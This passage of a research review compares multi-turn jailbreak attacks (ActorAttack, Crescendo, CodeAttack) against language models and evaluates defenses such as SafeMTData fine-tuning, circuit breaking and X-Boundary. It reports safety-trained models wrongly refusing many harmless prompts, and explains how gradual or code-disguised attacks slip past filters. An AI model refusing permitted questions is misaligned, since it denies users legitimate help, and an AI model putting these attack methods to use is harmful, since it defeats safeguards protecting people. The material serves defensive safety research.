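The limited setting cut ActorAttack's success rate by more than half on every model. Crescendo's hardly changed, and on GPT-4o it rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, measured before requiring the judges to agree. Crescendo was ahead on all four targets, the reverse of the order in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

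The limit of one actor removes the feature that Ren and colleagues consider most important, so this tests single ActorAttack conversations more than the complete method. But their own data also suggest that a narrow search has a modest success rate, since conversations built on a single type of actor worked for only 44% of requests to GPT-4o. The attacker model may also have affected the results, because ActorAttack relies on it to identify suitable actors and predict the target's answers, and the method fell short of its published rates even with five actors.

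Zhang and colleagues traced most of the difference between attacks to how the questions are written. Crescendo writes each question after reading the target's last reply, whereas ActorAttack plans the series in advance and revises a question only after a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's method of writing questions with the other attacks' methods, its success rate on GPT-4o fell substantially. Ren and colleagues were right that pre-written questions can work on many models, but questions that respond to the target's last reply seem to work better.

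Zhang and colleagues also cast some doubt on the value of planning for variety. They compared Crescendo with XTeaming, an attack that plans several distinct strategies in advance, much as ActorAttack chooses several actors. XTeaming's opening questions varied more between runs than Crescendo's, but the two attacks were almost equally varied when averaged over whole conversations, perhaps because every conversation has to end at the same harmful goal.

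On the strictest count, a single ActorAttack conversation succeeded for 18.9% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Lu and colleagues found that the same model complied with 11.7% of plain requests. The comparison is rough because the studies used different judges and selections of requests, but it suggests that one such conversation may help an attacker fairly little compared with asking directly. The case for a broad gap in safety training therefore depends heavily on results where the attacker can try several routes. Repeated attempts are still a realistic threat, because a determined user can start as many conversations as they like.

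### Newer models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in these tests. It was more resistant than the older models, but for 25.8% of requests, the attack with five actors still produced answers that all three judges considered harmful. Researchers still use ActorAttack for comparison, often on old models. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (October 2026) uses it as a baseline for a new attack but tests only Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models.

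Results for other multi-turn attacks suggest how later models might respond. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo with at most 20 exchanges and a single judge. It worked on 21% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63% to Gemini 3 Pro and 65% to DeepSeek-V3.2. XTeaming, whose advance planning is closer to ActorAttack's, worked on 0.6% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, 3% to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 40% to Gemini 3 Pro and 73% to DeepSeek-V3.2. Resistance to gradual attacks differs between developers, and a low success rate for one attack doesn't guarantee a low rate for another.

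*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 10,000 multi-turn prompts on models including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some categories of request that seemed safe in single messages were much more likely to get harmful answers over several messages. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested newer models, with five conversations each for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, but three of those succeeded with the first message. Only the fourth, against GPT-5.2, depended on a follow-up after a refusal, so the study offers little evidence about gradual attacks like ActorAttack.

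## SafeMTData and the defenses tested against the two attacks

Developers can defend a finished model by checking or altering its inputs and outputs, or by training it further. Researchers have tried both approaches against CodeAttack and ActorAttack. The checks are easy to add but missed most of CodeAttack's harmful answers. Further training worked much better against ActorAttack, but it often made the models also refuse harmless questions.

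### Filters and altered prompts

Ren and colleagues tested three existing defenses against the stack version of CodeAttack. OpenAI's moderation tool checks a model's answer for harmful content. Paraphrasing has GPT-4 reword the prompt before the model sees it. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the characters of a prompt, by inserting, swapping or overwriting some of them, and inspects the resulting answers. The attack success rates were as follows:

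| Defense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | CodeLlama-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 86% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Moderation tool | 82% | 86% | 82% | 84% | 78% |
| Paraphrasing | 84% | 84% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| SmoothLLM, insertion | 82% | 34% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| SmoothLLM, swapping | 82% | 52% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| SmoothLLM, overwriting | 82% | 40% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

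Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM both rely on attacks being fragile. Some jailbreaks add a near-gibberish string found by computer search, and changing a few characters breaks it. A CodeAttack prompt is a coherent program, which a model can still follow after a typo or rewording.

SmoothLLM did help on GPT-4-1106, but probably because of its keyword check rather than because its random changes disrupted the attack. SmoothLLM decides whether an answer is safe by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", which GPT-4-1106 tends to include even in harmful answers. This check could also flag a harmless answer that explains what is illegal, and Ren and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

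The moderation tool's failure is more surprising, because in the ActorAttack study OpenAI's tool flagged more answers as harmful than people did. The form of the answers may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues also had models judge their own CodeAttack answers, both as the original code and as plain text extracted from it. The table shows the share that each model flagged as harmful, next to GPT-4's verdict:

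| Model | Own answers as code | Own answers as text | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 72% | 86% | 86% |
| Claude-1 | 26% | 58% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 68% | 84% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7b | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama-2-70b | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| CodeLlama-70b | 98% | 6% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 flagged less than half as many answers when it read them as code. Some models missed the harmful content, while others noticed it but argued that the code didn't directly fulfil the user's request. This is better evidence for mismatched generalization than the attack success rates are. A model that only judges an answer has no program to complete, so a habit of completing code can't explain why it overlooks the harm.

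The result also suggests that extracting the text from code before checking it would be an easy improvement. However, Ren and colleagues did not test how often the models would flag harmless answers. This matters because CodeLlama flagged nearly all the code in reaction to sensitive words, and it often declined to evaluate the extracted text at all.

Against ActorAttack, Ren and colleagues considered two defenses that change only the prompt. Rephrasing rewords the user's message. Robust prompt optimization adds protective text found by an automated search against known attacks. Neither seems well suited to ActorAttack, because its questions contain no strange strings to remove and mean much the same after rewording. Ren and colleagues also tried retraining the model, which required examples of the attack.

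### How Ren and colleagues built SafeMTData

Ren and colleagues released the SafeMTData dataset with ActorAttack. Its training part contains 1,680 conversations in which the model eventually refuses. To make them, the researchers took 600 harmful instructions from the training data of an earlier defense and removed any that overlapped with HarmBench. They then had the language model WizardLM-2 run ActorAttack against DeepSeek's chat model. Each instruction could contribute up to three successful conversations.

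Ren and colleagues replaced the first harmful answer in each conversation with a refusal written by DeepSeek's model. If the third answer was the first harmful one, for instance, the training example keeps the first two exchanges and has the model refuse the third question. They chose this point because the earlier answers in an attack can be misused even if they don't fully achieve the attacker's goal.

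They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on these conversations, mixed with twice as many ordinary ones from a general collection called UltraChat. The first two rows below are attack success rates, and the others are scores on tests of ability:

| Test | Before training | 500 conversations | 1,680 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 78% | 34% | 32% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 14% | 12% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.9 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
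| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 55.5 | 52.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.5 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

Most of the safety gain came from the first 500 conversations. The larger set lowered each attack's success rate by only two more points, while the mathematics and programming scores fell further. The size of the larger set is uncertain, because the 2024 version of the paper reports the same scores for 1,000 conversations.

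Crescendo is the more informative test, since the training data contained none of its conversations. Its success rate halved, nearly as large a proportional drop as ActorAttack's. But the rate was already low before the training because Ren and colleagues limited Crescendo to five exchanges in this test. In their main comparison, it had worked on 60% of requests to the same model. Both attacks also approach a harmful subject gradually in plain English, so the result doesn't show whether the training would help against an unfamiliar kind of input such as code.

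### Circuit breaking

Fine-tuning on refusals teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Circuit breaking, the defense whose training data supplied the 600 instructions, targets the harmful answer instead. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and circuit breaking changes the model so that its representations of harmful questions and answers no longer resemble the original ones. This disrupts the model when it begins to write something harmful, so in principle the wording of the request should matter less.

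Ren and colleagues found partial support for this idea. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking trained only on single-message examples reduced ActorAttack's success rate to 28%, slightly lower than the 32% they reached by fine-tuning on SafeMTData. Adding multi-turn examples to the circuit-breaking training reduced it further, to 16.5%.

Which of the two methods works better depends on the test. In the X-Boundary study by Lu and colleagues, circuit breaking with single-message examples reduced the attack success rate from 58.5% to 36.5%, while fine-tuning on SafeMTData reduced it to 19.5%. Adding multi-turn examples to circuit breaking again lowered the rate, to 16.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless questions the model refused on one test from 26% to 52%.

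### Over-refusal and X-Boundary

That test was PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A typical question of this kind asks how methamphetamine damages the body. Lu and colleagues used PHTest and three similar tests to measure over-refusal after several kinds of safety training. Besides fine-tuning and circuit breaking, they tried preference training, which shows the model a refusal and a harmful answer to the same question and rewards it for favouring the refusal. They also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to make harmful answers less likely. On Llama-3-8B, the results were:

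| Defense | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | Refusals on PHTest | Average refusals on four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 34% | 13.7% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuning on SafeMTData | 19.5% | 8% | 57.3% | 37.2% |
| Preference training | 17.5% | 14% | 41% | 26.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5% | 12% | 35.3% | 18.6% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5% | 10% | 52% | 34.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10% | 28.7% | 14.8% |

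After fine-tuning on SafeMTData, the model refused more than half of PHTest's harmless prompts. The same happened with Mistral-7B and two Qwen models. The original SafeMTData experiment could not have detected this because its ability tests contain mathematics problems and programming tasks, which a cautious model has no reason to refuse.

Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to the models' internal representations. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects have representations close to those of harmful ones, so training that disrupts or redirects the harmful representations also affects the harmless ones. Their method, X-Boundary, tries to separate the two groups while removing the harmful one. It minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, which measure how far the model is from the desired result.

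The erase loss is the one circuit breaking uses. Let *R*(*x*) be the model's current representation of a text *x* and *R*₀(*x*) its representation before training. For *n* harmful question-and-answer pairs *h*,

*L*ₑ = (1/*n*) × Σ max(0, cos(*R*(*h*), *R*₀(*h*))).

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss therefore falls to zero once the model's representation of harmful text is at right angles to the original one.

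The retain loss keeps everything else in place. It covers ordinary conversations, harmless answers to sensitive questions, and refusals of harmful requests. For each of these *n* texts it measures how far the representation has moved:

*L*ᵣ = (1/*n*) × Σ ‖*R*(*x*) − *R*₀(*x*)‖.

The separate loss is the new part. It compares a refusal *r* of a harmful request with a sensitive but harmless question and its answer, *b*:

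*L*ₛ = (1/*n*) × Σ max(0, cos(*R*(*r*), *R*₀(*b*))).

The formula uses refusals because the other two losses together tend to push harmful representations towards refusals. Keeping refusals away from the harmless examples therefore keeps the disrupted harmful material away from them too. The total loss is

*L* = *c*ᵣ*L*ᵣ + *c*ₑ*L*ₑ + *c*ₛ*L*ₛ,

where the weight on retaining grows during training and the other two shrink.

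ActorAttack succeeded 16.5% of the time against both X-Boundary and circuit breaking, but X-Boundary refused 28.7% of the PHTest prompts, compared with 52% for circuit breaking. Much of that improvement came from better data. Adding up to 500 harmless examples on sensitive subjects to circuit breaking had already lowered its refusal rate to 35.3%, and the separate loss accounts for the rest. The harmless examples could not replace the separate loss, because attack success hardly fell when one of the team's experiments used 500 of them without it. X-Boundary also left the model's mathematics and programming scores almost unchanged, but the model refused twice as many PHTest prompts as it had before any of this training.

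A lower attack success rate can mean that a model has become better at recognizing harmful requests or simply that it refuses more of everything. One rough way to separate these is an index from medical testing, Youden's *J*. Applied here, it is

*J* = (1 − attack success rate) − over-refusal rate.

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Calculated from the ActorAttack and PHTest figures, the scores are 0.28 for the undefended Llama-3-8B, 0.23 for the version fine-tuned on SafeMTData, 0.32 for circuit breaking and 0.55 for X-Boundary. Fine-tuning on SafeMTData made the model refuse more, but by this measure it did not make the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

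The results are less discouraging on XSTest, another of the four tests, which uses harmless questions written by hand. The fine-tuned model scores 0.53 on it, and the undefended one scores 0.35. The training probably taught the model something real about harmful conversations but also made it more wary in general, especially on the prompts in PHTest. The training settings may also matter, since Lu and colleagues used a higher learning rate than Ren and colleagues.

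All four tests use single prompts. A more direct test of multi-turn training would use harmless conversations that start with a historical figure and move to a sensitive subject for a legitimate reason. SafeMTData has many conversations that turn harmful but no matching ones that stay harmless, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse both kinds.

### Training on the course of a conversation

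Two later methods also correct replies that come before the harmful one. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, train an attacking model and a target model against each other for three rounds. At a chosen point in a conversation, the target model produces two possible replies, *r* and *r*′, and the conversation continues from each to its end. A reward model then scores how harmless and helpful the two endings are. The training minimizes

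*L* = [(1/*η*)(log(*p*₁(*r*)/*p*₀(*r*)) − log(*p*₁(*r*′)/*p*₀(*r*′))) − (*S* − *S*′)]²,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the model's probabilities for a reply before and after the update, *S* and *S*′ are the scores of the endings, and *η* sets how strongly the scores change the model. The model becomes more likely to give whichever reply leads to the better ending. An innocent-looking question can therefore call for a more careful reply if answering it freely tends to lead to harm.

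On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, three rounds cut ActorAttack's success rate from 43.5% to 12.5%. The rate for RedQueen, in which the user pretends to want to prevent harm, fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. Guo and colleagues count both attacks as unfamiliar to the model, although they based their attacking model's strategies on existing multi-turn methods, and one of those strategies, reversing the apparent purpose of a request, is much like RedQueen's. The effect on over-refusal is unclear because their results table shows the XSTest score improving from 0.283 to 0.231, while their text describes a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals.

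In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use search to find the risky moments in a conversation. Their program simulates many attacks, branching at each message, and records how often the attacks that pass through each point succeed. Where the risk is high, they have a model write a safer reply and train the target to prefer it, even if the original reply was not yet harmful. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 14% to 1%, while standard preference training lowered it to 4%. Ren and colleagues measured a starting rate of 78%, far above the 14% here, so only comparisons within the MUSE study are meaningful.

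The method also helped Qwen2.5-7B, although Yan and colleagues had generated the training conversations by attacking Llama-3-8B. It cut ActorAttack's success rate on Qwen from 57% to 14.5%, while standard preference training cut it only to 38.5%. Yan and colleagues' own attack still worked on 47.5% of requests to the retrained Qwen. They checked that the models kept their abilities but did not test for over-refusal, so part of the gain could again come from refusing more.

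Yan and colleagues also tested the retrained models on attacks that use a single message, which the training data did not include. These are the success rates before and after training:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (reworded requests) | 9.5% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 19% → 2% |
| CipherChat (ciphers) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 68.5% → 43% |
| Code-based attack | 27.5% → 26% | 59% → 48.5% | 35.5% → 31.5% |
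| Translation into other languages | 80% → 42.5% | 63.5% → 41% | 75% → 75.5% |

After the training, PAIR, which rewords a request in ordinary language, almost never succeeded, but the code-based attack was little affected. Mismatched generalization predicts this difference if the models learned to refuse from conversations in ordinary language. The translation results fit that prediction less well, because the Llama models improved greatly and Qwen did not improve. Yan and colleagues call the code-based attack CodeAttack but cite a different 2023 method of the same name, so it may not be the one Ren and colleagues designed.

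However, safety training can work against attacks written in code even when it includes no code examples. Yuan and colleagues had greatly weakened CodeAttack by teaching models to refuse partway through an answer. The behavior a model learns may matter as much as the inputs it learns from.

### Reasoning about safety and checking whole conversations

A model that reasons about safety rules before it answers might cope better with unfamiliar inputs, because a rule applies however a request is worded. The evidence so far suggests such reasoning helps more against disguised requests than against gradual ones. CodeAttack rarely worked on o1-preview or GPT-5, which both reason before answering, while ActorAttack succeeded much more often. The cause is uncertain, because the GPT-5 results come from separate studies with different requests and judges, and OpenAI's models differ from others in more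 than their reasoning. CodeAttack's high success rate on DeepSeek-R1 shows that reasoning is not enough without suitable safety training.

Defenses designed for ordinary models may also work less well on reasoning models. Lu and colleagues tested their defense, X-Boundary, and two others on a small version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Circuit breaking reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%. Fine-tuning on SafeMTData reduced it to 44.5% but raised refusals on PHTest from 4.7% to 65%. X-Boundary reduced attack success to 34% with 12% refusals, though the model wrote shorter reasoning on some tests. The retraining that changed how a model reasoned and taught it to refuse when a conversation turned towards harm is more promising.

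A separate guardrail, a program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model, can leave the model itself unchanged. *SoK* classifies guardrails partly by how much they read at once: individual words, a single prompt or answer, or the whole conversation. An attack then succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer and the guardrail lets it through:

P(success) = P(harmful answer) × P(guardrail allows it | harmful answer).

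In the CodeAttack tests, the moderation tool lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 84% to 82%. It let through about 98% of the harmful answers (82/84), perhaps because the disguise that fooled the model also fooled the tool.

Reading the whole conversation helps against ActorAttack because each of the attack's questions looks harmless by itself. The finding that models' internal signs of harm become more consistent as a conversation goes on also supports this approach. It doesn't help against CodeAttack, which fits in a single message. To catch that attack, a classifier has to recognize harm in code, and its training may not cover that any better than the model's does. A guardrail that reads answers has another chance to catch ActorAttack, because the attack ends with harmful text in plain English. To keep that text from reaching the user, though, the system has to hold back each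 answer until the check is finished, which delays answers for everyone.
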